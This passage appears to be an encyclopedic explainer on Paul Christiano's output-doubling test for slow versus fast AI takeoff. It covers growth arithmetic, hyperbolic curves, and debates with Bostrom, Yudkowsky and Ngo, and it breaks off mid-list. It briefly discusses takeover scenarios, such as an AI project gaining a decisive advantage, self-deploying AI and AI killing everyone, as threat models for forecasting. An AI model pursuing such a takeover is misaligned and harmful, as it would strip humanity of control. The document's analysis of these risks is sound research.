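# Economic output doublings as a test of slow or fast AI takeoff

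## World output, growth rates and the meaning of takeoff

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether AI will visibly transform the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, or only afterwards. In 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the doubling test, which expresses that disagreement in terms of economic statistics. Under the test, the rise of AI to dominance (its "takeoff") is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling happens before any four-year doubling is complete.

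Whether the economy changes before or after the most powerful AI systems arrive matters to anyone who has to prepare for them. If it changes before, governments, companies and the public will live through some years in which weaker AI systems drive extraordinary growth, and the world will already have changed a great deal when the most powerful systems arrive. If it changes only afterwards, the world may look much as it does today until shortly before one AI project gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

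### What world output measures

World output, or gross world product, is the total value of the final goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. A final good is one that its buyer does not use up in making something else to sell. A loaf of bread counts, but the baker's flour is not counted separately because the price of the loaf already covers it. Machines and buildings count as final goods because firms keep them for years, so building a data centre adds to output before the computers inside it have done any work.

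For a single country, the same kind of total is called gross domestic product (GDP). Statisticians can calculate it by adding up what people spend or what they earn, because one person's purchase is another's income. Holden Karnofsky's *What is Economic Growth?*, on Cold Takes, gives two examples of things both methods leave out: entertainment that someone makes and gives away without selling advertising, and the unpaid work that family members do for each other. Output can also rise because there are more people, without anyone becoming richer.

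Adding up countries' output requires a common unit. The usual methods are to convert at market exchange rates, which is simpler, or at purchasing power parity, which allows for the fact that a dollar buys more in a poor country than in a rich one. The October edition of the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a table of forecasts on each basis. Its headline figures use purchasing power parity, which gives more weight to poorer countries. Because several large poorer countries grow quickly, these figures tend to be higher, usually by well under one percentage point of growth a year. That difference is small compared with the growth rates at issue in the doubling test.

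The adjustment for prices matters much more. Nominal output is measured at each year's prices, while real output is adjusted to remove price changes. Cold Takes illustrates the difference with an island of ten people who produce only rice and beans. In the first year they produce 10,000 servings of each at $10 a serving, so nominal output is $200,000. In the second year two more people join, production rises to 12,000 servings of each, and the price rises to $15 a serving. Nominal output is now $360,000, or 1.8 times what it was. Since prices are 1.5 times what they were, real output has grown by a factor of 1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2, or 20%. Food production and population also grew by 20%, so the amount of food per person is unchanged.

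Only real growth counts towards the doubling test, because printing money could otherwise double measured output just by raising prices. Adjusting for inflation is easy in the island example because both prices rise in the same proportion. But when some prices fall steeply while others rise, statisticians have to decide how much weight to give each good, and AI could make that choice unusually important.

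### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate is the percentage by which real output rises from one year to the next, so that growth of 100% means a doubling. The doubling time is how long output takes to become twice as large. Each can be worked out from the other. If output grows at a steady rate *g*, then after *T* years it is (1 + *g*)^*T* times its starting level. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *g* gives

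*g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1,

and solving for *T* instead gives *T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after four years, from a start of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 113 |
| 9.1% | 8 years | 141 |
| 18.9% | 4 years | 200 |
| 41% | 2 years | 400 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,600 |

Doubling output in four years takes less than 25% growth a year (100% divided by four), because growth compounds. At 25% a year, output would multiply by 2.44 in four years. Growth also doesn't have to be steady. An economy that grew by 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% in successive years would just about double, although its growth in the first year was only a little above the rate needed to double in eight years.

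World output is growing far more slowly than a four-year or one-year doubling would require. According to the IMF's October 2026 forecast, reported in Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), output grew by 3.5% in 2025 and will grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) had forecast 3.0% for 2026. At 3.1% a year, output rises by about 13% in four years and takes just under 23 years to double. Doubling in four years would require roughly six times that growth rate, and doubling in one year about thirty-two times.

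In the same forecast, India is the fastest-growing major economy, with growth of 7% in 2026 (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). At that pace, even India's output would take a little over ten years to double, rather than eight.

Doubling times are misleading if they include inflation. The IMF expects consumer prices worldwide to rise by 4.7% in 2026. If prices overall rise at roughly that rate, nominal output is growing by about 8% a year and would double in nine years, but well over half of that growth is higher prices.

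Events that economists regard as severe change world growth very little compared with what a four-year doubling would require. In 2026 war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. Xinhua reported an IMF estimate that the closure would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points if nothing had offset it, but that rerouted oil and higher production elsewhere reduced the loss to about 0.3 points. The boom in AI investment raised growth and helped lead the IMF to increase its forecast by 0.1 points between July and October. For output to double in four years, annual world growth would have to average almost sixteen points more than it does now.

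The test uses total world output, so a boom in one place can meet it only if that place has a large economy or grows enormously. If a country produced a quarter of world output and output elsewhere stayed constant, that country's output would have to increase fivefold in a year for world output to double.

It is hard to say what life would be like at such rates. Cold Takes gives a very rough picture of 100% annual growth, in which the world would change and expand about as much each year as it now does in a few decades.

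### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth at a constant rate is exponential, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. An economy that grows by 3% a year forever will never double in four years, or even in twenty, although its output will eventually be immense. The growth rate has to rise for either of the doublings in Christiano's test to happen.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, an economy grows hyperbolically if its growth rate doubles whenever its output doubles. The table compares such an economy with an exponential one. Both start with an output of 100 and a growth rate of about 3% a year, close to the world's present rate.

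| Output | Year on the exponential path | Year on the hyperbolic path |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 23 | 16 |
| 400 | 45 | 24 |
| 800 | 68 | 28 |
| 1,600 | 91 | 30 |
| 3,200 | 114 | 31 |

On the hyperbolic path, the doublings take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years. Output in year *t* is 3,200 / (32 − *t*), and the growth rate at any moment is 1 / (32 − *t*). The next doubling would take half a year and the one after that a quarter, so infinitely many doublings would occur before year 32, when the formula gives an infinite output. No real economy can produce infinite output, so a hyperbolic curve can only describe a stretch of history, until some limit takes effect.

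For a long time the two paths are hard to tell apart. After eight years the exponential economy has reached about 128 and the hyperbolic one about 133, a difference that a few good or bad years could easily produce. After 28 years the hyperbolic economy is more than three times as large as the exponential one. A decade of ordinary growth figures is therefore weak evidence about which kind of path an economy is on. The numbers in the table are illustrative and not a forecast, but whether world output has in fact grown hyperbolically over the very long run bears directly on how likely each outcome of the doubling test is.

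### What "takeoff" means

The word "takeoff" comes from the idea that AI might matter little for a long time and then, over a shorter period, come to matter more than anything else. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes takeoff in roughly this way, as advanced AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one.

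The best-known classification of takeoffs is older than the doubling test and has nothing to do with output. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked how long it would take to get from a machine with the general intelligence of a human to one that is radically superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person. He sorted the possible answers by duration:

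- a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries;
- a moderate takeoff takes months or years;
- a fast takeoff takes minutes to days.

The length of a takeoff matters because it limits what people could do in response. Governments could pass laws and negotiate treaties during a takeoff that lasted decades, but if it lasted an afternoon, they could only do what they had already prepared.

Bostrom reasoned about the growth of intelligence. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, he modelled the rate of improvement in a system's intelligence as optimization power (the effort that goes into making the system smarter) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists that effort). He expected the effort to grow once AI reached human level, first because success would attract money and researchers and later because the AI would do most of the work of improving itself. He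 also thought recalcitrance might well fall. He therefore concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* argues that this case is weak, mainly because Bostrom had not shown that the effort going into a single project would grow so far beyond what other technologies attract.

Bostrom's takeoff begins at human-level AI and ends at superintelligence, but neither point is easy to date. AI systems do not reach human level at every task at once. If a system surpassed human programmers in one year and human managers six years later, two observers could reasonably disagree by six years about when the takeoff began, which could change its measured length from months to years. The end is also hard to date because there is no agreed measure of superintelligence. AI Impacts notes more generally that the criteria for whether a takeoff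 has occurred tend to be ambiguous.

Bostrom's takeoff starts at human-level AI, so it excludes whatever weaker systems do before then, including their effects on the economy. Suppose that over ten years AI short of human level pushes world growth up to 20% and holds it there long enough for output to double, and that a human-level system then appears and becomes superintelligent within a week. This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's durations but slow by the doubling test, provided output had not already doubled within a single year. Conversely, superintelligence might take thirty years to emerge from human-level AI, while output stayed on its old trend for most of that time and then doubled within a year. Bostrom would call that takeoff slow, but it would be fast by the doubling test.

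Other writers use further pairs of terms, such as hard and soft takeoff, or continuous and discontinuous, which do not correspond exactly to the doubling test either. A takeoff can be continuous, with no sudden jump, and still become extremely fast, as in the last few rows of the hyperbolic series. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with the alternative, since growth of 19% a year would be several times faster than any the world economy has sustained in modern times.

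## What the four-year and one-year doubling test says

Christiano set out the doubling test as a forecast in *Takeoff Speeds*, a February 2018 essay on his blog: "There will be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles", and this will come "before the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". He added in brackets: "Similarly, we'll see an 8 year doubling before a 2 year doubling, etc." Later works, including *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), quote these sentences as his definition of slow takeoff, which a person can accept while still expecting takeoff to be fast.

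"Doubles" means "at least doubles", so a four-year interval in which output triples also counts. The intervals can start on any date.

### Why the four years must be complete

If the four-year and one-year intervals may overlap, every growing economy passes the test. Suppose output first doubles within a year between January 2040 and January 2041. Because the economy was already growing, output was lower in January 2037 than in January 2040, so it more than doubled over the four years from January 2037 to January 2041. Those four years began three years before the one-year doubling did. An early reader of Christiano's forecast pointed out that this reading makes the forecast true by definition, and assumed he meant intervals that don't overlap.

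Requiring the four-year doubling to finish first doesn't solve the problem. Suppose growth jumps overnight from 3% a year to 100%. About ten and a half months later, output is twice what it was four years earlier, because three years of ordinary growth have supplied a small part of the increase. The first one-year doubling finishes about seven weeks after that, so the four-year doubling has finished first even though nearly all of its growth took place in those ten and a half months. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete…* (2022), is only about whether the eight-year doubling will finish before the two-year one, so taken literally it has the same weakness.

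When AI Impacts compared the test with historical data, it used a stricter version in which the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. More generally, before any period of *n* years in which output doubles, output must already have completed a doubling in 4*n* years or less. The test distinguishes slow from fast takeoff only if it is read this way.

### Jumps and pauses

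Under the strict version of the test, the simplest fast takeoff is a jump in annual growth from 3% to 100%. The first one-year doubling begins on the day of the jump, and output has risen by less than 13% over the previous four years.

Now suppose that growth pauses at 30% on its way up. If the pause lasts *x* years, the last four years before the final jump consist of 4 − *x* years at 3% and *x* years at 30%. Output doubles over those four years if

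1.03^(4 − *x*) × 1.3^*x* ≥ 2.

Taking logarithms gives *x* ≥ (ln 2 − 4 ln 1.03) / (ln 1.3 − ln 1.03), which is about 2.5 years. The same calculation works for other growth rates.

| Growth during the pause | Shortest pause that makes takeoff slow |
|---|---|
| 15% | no length is enough |
| 20% | about 3 years 9 months |
| 30% | about 2 years 6 months |
| 50% | about 18 months |
| 75% | about 13 months |

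A toy example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows what growth of 30% a year might involve. In it, automated factories could double their own number every two years. If they put three-quarters of their capacity into building more factories, their stock grows to 1.75 times its size every two years, or about 32% a year. An economy growing at that pace would double in a little over two years.

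At 15% annual growth, shown in the table, world output would quadruple in a decade, but it would rise by only 75% in any four years, so no four-year interval would contain a doubling. If growth then jumped to 100%, takeoff would count as fast under this test, even though the world economy had already grown for ten years at about five times its present rate.

Christiano's extension gives a more sensible answer in that case, because at 15% an eight-year doubling finishes long before any two-year doubling begins. The reverse can happen too. If growth jumps from 3% to 50% and stays there for several years before reaching 100%, a four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, but output doubles within two years without having doubled in the eight years before. Christiano's "etc." doesn't settle what to conclude when the comparisons disagree. The doubling test itself uses only the four-year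 and one-year comparison.

### Smooth acceleration and the factor of four

Growth may accelerate without any jumps. The standard example is a hyperbolic curve, on which output at time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *C*(*T* − *t*)^(−*a*).

Here *T* is the date at which the formula gives infinite output, *C* sets the scale, and *a* is a positive number. The hyperbolic economy in the earlier table, with output of 3,200 / (32 − *t*), has *a* = 1.

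Take a doubling that starts with *r* years left before *T* and ends with *s* years left. Since output doubles, (*s*/*r*)^(−*a*) = 2, which gives *s* = *r* × 2^(−1/*a*). The doubling therefore takes

*r* − *s* = *r*(1 − 2^(−1/*a*)) years.

It helps to write *q* for 2^(−1/*a*). The next doubling starts with *qr* years left, so it takes *q* times as long as the one before. By the same formula, the doubling that takes exactly one year starts with 1/(1 − *q*) years left. The doubling that takes exactly four years starts with 4/(1 − *q*) years left and ends with 4*q*/(1 − *q*) left. For the four-year doubling to end by the time the one-year doubling starts, it must end with at least as many years left:

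4*q*/(1 − *q*) ≥ 1/(1 − *q*), and so *q* ≥ 1/4.

Because 1/4 is 2^(−2), this is the same as 1/*a* ≤ 2, or *a* ≥ 1/2. Takeoff on a hyperbolic curve is slow exactly when each doubling takes at least a quarter as long as the one before.

| *a* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Years before *T* when the four-year doubling ends | Years before *T* when the one-year doubling begins | Takeoff |
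|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 9.7 | 3.4 | slow |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | slow |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.33 | slow, but only just |
| 1/3 | 0.125 | 0.57 | 1.14 | fast |

With *a* = 1, the four-year doubling runs from eight years before *T* to four years before it. A two-year doubling follows, and the one-year doubling begins two years before *T*. These are the doublings between years 24 and 31 of the earlier table.

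On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate rises by the same factor every time output doubles, and the rule counts takeoff as slow if that factor is no more than four. Past growth, at least as a smoothed average, was well within this limit. David Roodman, who has modelled very long-run world output, estimated in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that since 10,000 BCE the growth rate has risen roughly in proportion to output to the power 0.55. That corresponds to an *a* of about 1.8, with the growth rate rising by a little under 50% with each doubling. Actual growth may have been much less smooth than the fitted curve.

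Whether a hyperbolic curve passes the test depends only on the ratio of four years to one year. A curve that passes will therefore also have an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and a 1,000-year doubling before a 250-year one. Slate Star Codex's *1960* illustrates hyperbolic growth with an imaginary world that has 100 million people in 1 AD and a doubling time of 1,000 years that halves with each doubling. That world completes its 1,000-year doubling and then a 500-year one before the 250-year one begins.

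When *a* = 1/3, the curve has no jumps, but takeoff is still fast because the curve is too steep to pass the test. A path with two abrupt jumps, from 3% growth to 50% and two years later to 100%, does pass. The test therefore doesn't depend on continuity, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes Christiano's slow takeoff as continuous rather than discontinuous.

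The case also shows that the test counts very different takeoffs as "fast". On the smooth curve with *a* = 1/3, output rises by 65% in the four years before the one-year doubling begins. If growth instead jumps overnight from 3% to 100% a year, output rises by only 13% in those four years. People would experience these two futures very differently.

In a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40–50%, up from 30% when he wrote his own essay. Almost all of that probability was in scenarios quite close to the boundary between fast and slow. He also thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast by some plausible measures of output and slow by others.

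### Outcomes that are neither slow nor fast

Fast takeoff requires world output to double within a year, which may never happen. Growth might stay near 3% a year, or rise to 10% and level off there. Fast takeoff should not be defined as the failure of Christiano's forecast, because a world that grew by 3% a year forever would then count as having a fast takeoff.

The test is harder to apply if growth climbs to 30% a year and stays there for decades. Output soon completes a four-year doubling, but a one-year doubling never follows. Many people would naturally call this a slow takeoff, but strictly the test leaves it unclassified.

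On Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output…* (2018), which restates Christiano's forecast as a question, 221 forecasters together gave a 57% chance of a yes. On a related question, 92 forecasters gave only a 43% chance that output would double in any four-year interval before 2050. The first question is due to be settled in 2050, and a yes by then would require such a doubling, so its probability should be the lower of the two. The discrepancy may be partly due to different people answering the two questions. It is also likely that people answering the first question ignored futures in which neither doubling happens.

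A catastrophe could also come first. If a war or a pandemic wrecked the world economy before AI had much effect on growth, there would be no takeoff to classify. If AI itself killed everyone, the answer would depend on what counts as output. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests counting whatever AI systems go on to produce for their own purposes, as those systems would measure it. Under that convention, human extinction followed by an enormous expansion of machine industry would be a fast takeoff, provided output had not already doubled in four years. Otherwise, output would fall to zero and the one-year doubling would never occur. The convention has to be stipulated because ordinary output statistics rely on prices that people pay.

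If a disaster halved world output and reconstruction restored it within four years, the recovery would count as a four-year doubling under the test's literal wording, even though the world was no richer than before the disaster. It makes more sense to count only growth beyond the previous peak.

Christiano has also mentioned the possibility that a single dominant power halts economic growth before output has ever doubled in four years. This would not be a slow or a fast takeoff either, even if the power owed its position entirely to AI.

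### How slow is "slow"?

A slow takeoff can be over in a few years. On the hyperbolic curve, the time from the start of the four-year doubling to the end of the one-year doubling is seven years with *a* = 1 and only five with *a* = 1/2. The warning can be even shorter if growth rises in jumps. A pause of eighteen months at 50% growth is enough for the takeoff to count as slow, and at 99% growth the pause would need to last only about ten and a half months.

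The word "slow" also misleads because people can easily take "slow takeoff" to mean that powerful AI is a long way off. The test concerns the order of two doublings, not their dates, so a slow takeoff could begin next year and a fast one in 2060. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon complains that this confusion has wasted a great deal of time in arguments about AI and is likely to mislead policymakers next. Raemon weakly expects a gradual takeoff to arrive sooner, because AI would be speeding up the development of further AI all along. Raemon recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or "soft" and "hard", which at least don't suggest a long wait.

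Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* also treats "slow" as a misnomer, and compares gradual progress in AI to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year.

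### When the answer arrives

The test gives little warning of a fast takeoff. A completed four-year doubling rules one out only if no one-year doubling had begun by the time it ended, and confirming that can take up to another year. Until a four-year doubling is complete, as is the case now, ordinary growth figures are compatible with either outcome, because a fast takeoff would also follow years in which output hadn't doubled. Metaculus opened its question in March 2018 and scheduled it to resolve in January 2050.

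If takeoff is fast, official statistics might confirm it too late to be useful. Suppose annual growth jumped from 3% to 100% on 1 January, and statisticians published only calendar-year totals. That year's total would be about 46% higher than the previous year's, because output wouldn't reach double its starting rate until the end of December. The second year's total would be the first to double the one before. By the end of that year, before anyone had compiled the figures, the economy would be producing at four times its rate when growth jumped.

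### A leading country inside the world total

A takeoff confined to one country can look different in the world total. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Suppose a country of that size jumped from 3% growth to doubling its output every year, while the rest of the world kept growing at 3%. By its own output, the country would have a fast takeoff. World output would grow by 27% in the first year, 41% in the second and 57% in the third, and would complete a four-year doubling a little over two years after the jump. It would never quite double within a single year, because slower growth elsewhere would keep world growth below 100%. The outcome for the world would be unclassified, or a slow takeoff if growth later rose further.

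For anyone worried about a decisive advantage, the country's share of world output may matter more than world output itself. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues, tentatively, that if larger economies come to grow faster than smaller ones, a country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could increase its share until it produced almost everything. The main uncertainty in the paper is whether the leader could stop its technology from spreading to other countries. The country in the example would pass half of world output about 20 months after its jump, almost six months before world output completed its four-year doubling.

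## Why Paul Christiano tied takeoff to economic output

Christiano used world output as a stand-in for AI's effects in general, including military ones. His case for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) rests on how technologies usually develop, and comes down to five steps:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so it usually comes first.
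2. Before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, therefore, someone will build AI that is slightly less powerful.
3. The slightly worse AI will have almost as large an effect, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.
4. So before AI raises annual growth to 100%, weaker AI will raise it to something like 50%.
5. The gap between those two events will probably be years, rather than months or decades.

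The argument depends heavily on the fifth step, because someone can accept the first four and still expect a fast takeoff. Starting from 3% annual growth, the economy needs about eighteen months at 50% to complete a four-year doubling. If the gap lasted only six months, output would have risen by about 36% over the previous four years, and takeoff would be fast.

Christiano's argument about investment gives some reason to expect a longer gap. It appears in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of a discussion in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, answered the essay passage by passage. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone six months earlier could have raised half as much to train one that would merely transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Similarly, a rival could have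 gained a large military advantage by spending less, earlier. Applied repeatedly, this reasoning suggests a series of weaker but very profitable systems going back several years.

### Why he chose output

Christiano called output growth "a good barometer for other transformative effects, including large military advantages". Output also puts different kinds of AI on one scale, because people pay both for software that one AI writes and for goods from a factory that another runs. Governments publish output figures, and historians have estimated them for earlier centuries, so a forecast about output can be compared with past growth and later shown to be wrong. Forecasts about intelligence are harder to test because there is no agreed unit for it.

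Christiano again insisted on something measurable in his later exchanges with Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that no one can tell from smooth trend lines when AI will gain the abilities that matter. Christiano replied that he would happily make gradualist predictions about the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it or its scores on any current benchmark, and that Yudkowsky could propose another measure if he thought these were wrong. In 2021 Christiano also mentioned AI revenue as a possible measure.

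Christiano recalled setting the factor of four roughly so that a fast takeoff would be more abrupt than anything in the historical record, though he later accepted that it might not be.

### The world in which powerful AI arrives

Christiano expected incredibly powerful AI to arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed, where most people were probably alarmed. He thought believers in a fast takeoff were imagining it arriving in a world much like that of 2018.

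Slow and fast takeoffs call for different preparations. As Astral Codex Ten explains, a slow takeoff gives researchers time to experiment on AI slightly below human level, and gives governments time to get involved. But many states and companies will be competing, and none will control the outcome. In a fast takeoff, researchers must have their methods for controlling AI ready in advance, without trial and error, although whoever builds the first such system may be able to use them without persuading anyone else. People who expect a slow takeoff therefore have more reason to work on steering governments and companies, and less reason to settle every technical detail beforehand.

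Christiano did not think a slow takeoff would be safe, and he warned that people could easily fail to respond well unless they had prepared. He also thought some plans would work only in a slow takeoff and others only in a fast one.

Christiano writes that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. This makes sense if superintelligent AI arrives on the same date either way. Suppose it arrives in ten years. If annual growth stays at 3% until then, output reaches 1.34 times its starting level. If annual growth is 3% for six years and 30% for the next four, output reaches 3.4 times its starting level.

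Yudkowsky objected to holding the date fixed because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* (2020) and Raemon both argue that a slow takeoff would bring those effects sooner, because weaker AI would speed up AI research.

### Three claims that the argument joins

Christiano's argument starts with what engineers can build and ends with economic statistics. To get from one to the other, it needs three claims:

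- Capability is continuous, so the best AI systems improve without large jumps.
- Impact follows capability, so a slightly less capable system has nearly as large an effect.
- Measured output follows impact, so those effects appear in world output fully enough, and soon enough, to produce a four-year doubling.

AI's capability can improve continuously even if its impact on the world changes discontinuously. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how quickly AI improves around human level from how quickly its effect on the world increases. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, the same rate of improvement transforms society.

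Economic output can also fail to reflect AI's impact. An AI system might give an army a decisive advantage without adding much to world output, or regulators might keep a useful system off the market for years.

Capability could even jump while output accelerates gradually, because businesses take years to adopt the new systems. The doubling test would then count takeoff as slow. Neither a slow nor a fast result would prove whether AI had improved continuously or in a jump.

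### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two lineages separated only several million years ago, yet humans have taken over the world and chimpanzees have almost no technology. Astral Codex Ten notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

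Seven million years is about 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The essay applies the same fraction to AI's history since the mid-1950s and gets about one year. If AI went from chimpanzee level to human level in a year, and chimpanzee-level AI was nearly useless, economic output would not have a four-year doubling first.

Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. Being slightly better at science does little to improve a chimpanzee's chances of leaving offspring. Passing on knowledge mostly benefits the group and later generations, but natural selection acts largely on individuals and doesn't favor traits for their future benefits. Evolution could therefore go a very long time without making simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company with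 excellent products that forgot to set up a sales department. Once it sets one up, it goes from selling almost nothing to selling millions of units.

AI developers do select for usefulness, and they have a strong incentive to look for a simple change that would make their systems much better. Christiano therefore expected the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee to be very unlike a chimpanzee, and almost certainly capable enough to give its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018.

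Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) splits this answer into two claims. Ngo gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI.

One of his reasons for doubt is that culture may be of little use until animals can copy each other reliably. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first error comes on average at the tenth attempt, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and at 95% it comes at the twentieth. So a small gain in memory or social skill can double how long a skill survives. Culture might therefore have become useful quite suddenly, even if evolution had been selecting for it all along.

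Ngo's doubts about humans come partly from the history of AI. Researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. Developers may also be unable to specify the abilities they want when training AI systems, so training, like evolution, may select for something else.

A reply in the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* defends Christiano by comparing evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. The student's progress looks sudden if you measure only algebra, but only because the earlier study was aimed at physics. On this view, it doesn't matter whether humans are cleverer than evolution, because even clumsy developers would make fairly gradual progress if they kept choosing the more useful system.

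That works only if the designs in between are useful, and Ngo's copying example casts doubt on this. Christiano's answer weakens the chimpanzee comparison as evidence for a jump, but it is not evidence that progress will be smooth. Yudkowsky responds that human evolution still shows how a small change in design can produce a much more general intelligence.

### A missing insight and the case of nuclear weapons

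Another argument for a fast takeoff is that AI will be of limited use until someone discovers a key insight. Christiano replied that technologies have rarely developed this way, and that past AI applications depended relatively little on such insights.

A related argument is that AI will become far more powerful once it crosses a threshold of universality, after which it could learn to do almost anything given enough time. Christiano answers that if universality is so useful, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early. The first universal systems would then be weak and improve gradually.

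*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* explains that most technologies improve gradually because they combine many smaller inventions and usually work fairly well without some of them. Early guns were worse than crossbows in several ways and improved over centuries. Powered flight arrived much more abruptly, partly because few people were working on it and partly because there is little middle ground between flying and not flying. Neglect is unlikely to cause a jump in AI, given how much money the field now attracts, but a lack of middle ground is harder to rule out.

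Christiano accepted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his argument. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the first ones increased explosive power per kilogram by about 7,000 years' worth of progress at the previous rate. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests a physical cause. Nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and nothing falls within a wide range between the two.

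The jump is much less clear in cost. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, producing one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT. These figures are rough, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Cost matters to an argument about economic output because a technology can be thousands of times more powerful per kilogram and still add little to growth if it costs as much as what it replaces. But the atomic bomb also changed military power abruptly without any comparable change in world output, which counts against using output as a measure of military advantage.

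Christiano said he would be fairly persuaded of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were nearly as strong as those for expecting nuclear weapons to arrive in a jump. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* also casts doubt on whether the nuclear case makes a similarly abrupt change in AI much more likely. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to put the chance of a large jump in AI above the very low rate for technology in general, although it leaves the question open.

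### Deployment lag

Businesses take years to make full use of new software, but a powerful enough AI might deploy itself within days. AI's effect on the economy could therefore jump even if its capabilities rose smoothly. Christiano replied that between these extremes there will be AI that takes an intermediate length of time to deploy.

That may be true but not enough for his forecast. Suppose one AI system could raise growth to 50% but would need three years to spread through the economy, and after one year a second system arrives that can deploy itself in weeks. The first system is an intermediate one with an intermediate lag, but most of its effect never reaches the output figures. For the forecast to be right, useful AI has to spread before much better AI replaces it. Yudkowsky doubts it will, because he thinks laws and bureaucracy hold back adoption more than technology does.

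### Self-improvement

The remaining objection is that progress will explode once AI starts improving itself. Christiano agreed that AI would speed up AI research, but argued that "there will be AI that is mediocre at self-improvement" before there is AI that is great at it. In his view, AI adds another, faster step to hyperbolic growth. He also expected no jump when humans left the process completely, because by then they would be improving its output only modestly.

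*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* points out that self-improvement implies very fast progress once AI reaches human level, but doesn't determine how progress will speed up before then. A jump requires a threshold below which an AI's attempts to improve itself would die out and above which each improvement would lead to more. Christiano considered this essentially the same as the universality argument, while Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, which behaves very differently just above and just below its critical point.

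In the discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano gave another reason to expect the gap to last years. He asked why AI would overtake humans only when its capability was doubling every ten seconds, rather than every year. If AI improves gradually, it should overtake human researchers when it contributes about as much as they do, and he guessed that its impact would then take about a year to double.

A calculation shows why that doubling time matters. Suppose the economy without AI produces 100 and grows by 3% a year, while AI adds 1 and its contribution doubles every year. AI overtakes the rest of the economy after almost seven years. By then world output has just doubled over four years, but it has not doubled within any single year. If AI's contribution doubled every month instead, it would overtake the rest of the economy in under seven months. World output would double in that time, after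 years of almost ordinary growth.

Christiano's one-year estimate assumes that people use AI to speed up AI research as soon as it can help. He thought a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to do so for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities, and then one day became willing.

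## Whether world output has ever skipped the slower doubling

Christiano chose the factor of four roughly so that a fast takeoff would be unprecedented. In 2020, AI Impacts checked this against the historical record. World output has never doubled in four years, let alone one, so it looked for the same pattern over longer periods.

They took their figures from Wikipedia, which drew mostly on estimates by the economic historian J. Bradford DeLong. For each date they worked out how long output had taken to double, then looked for an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. They found two apparent exceptions:

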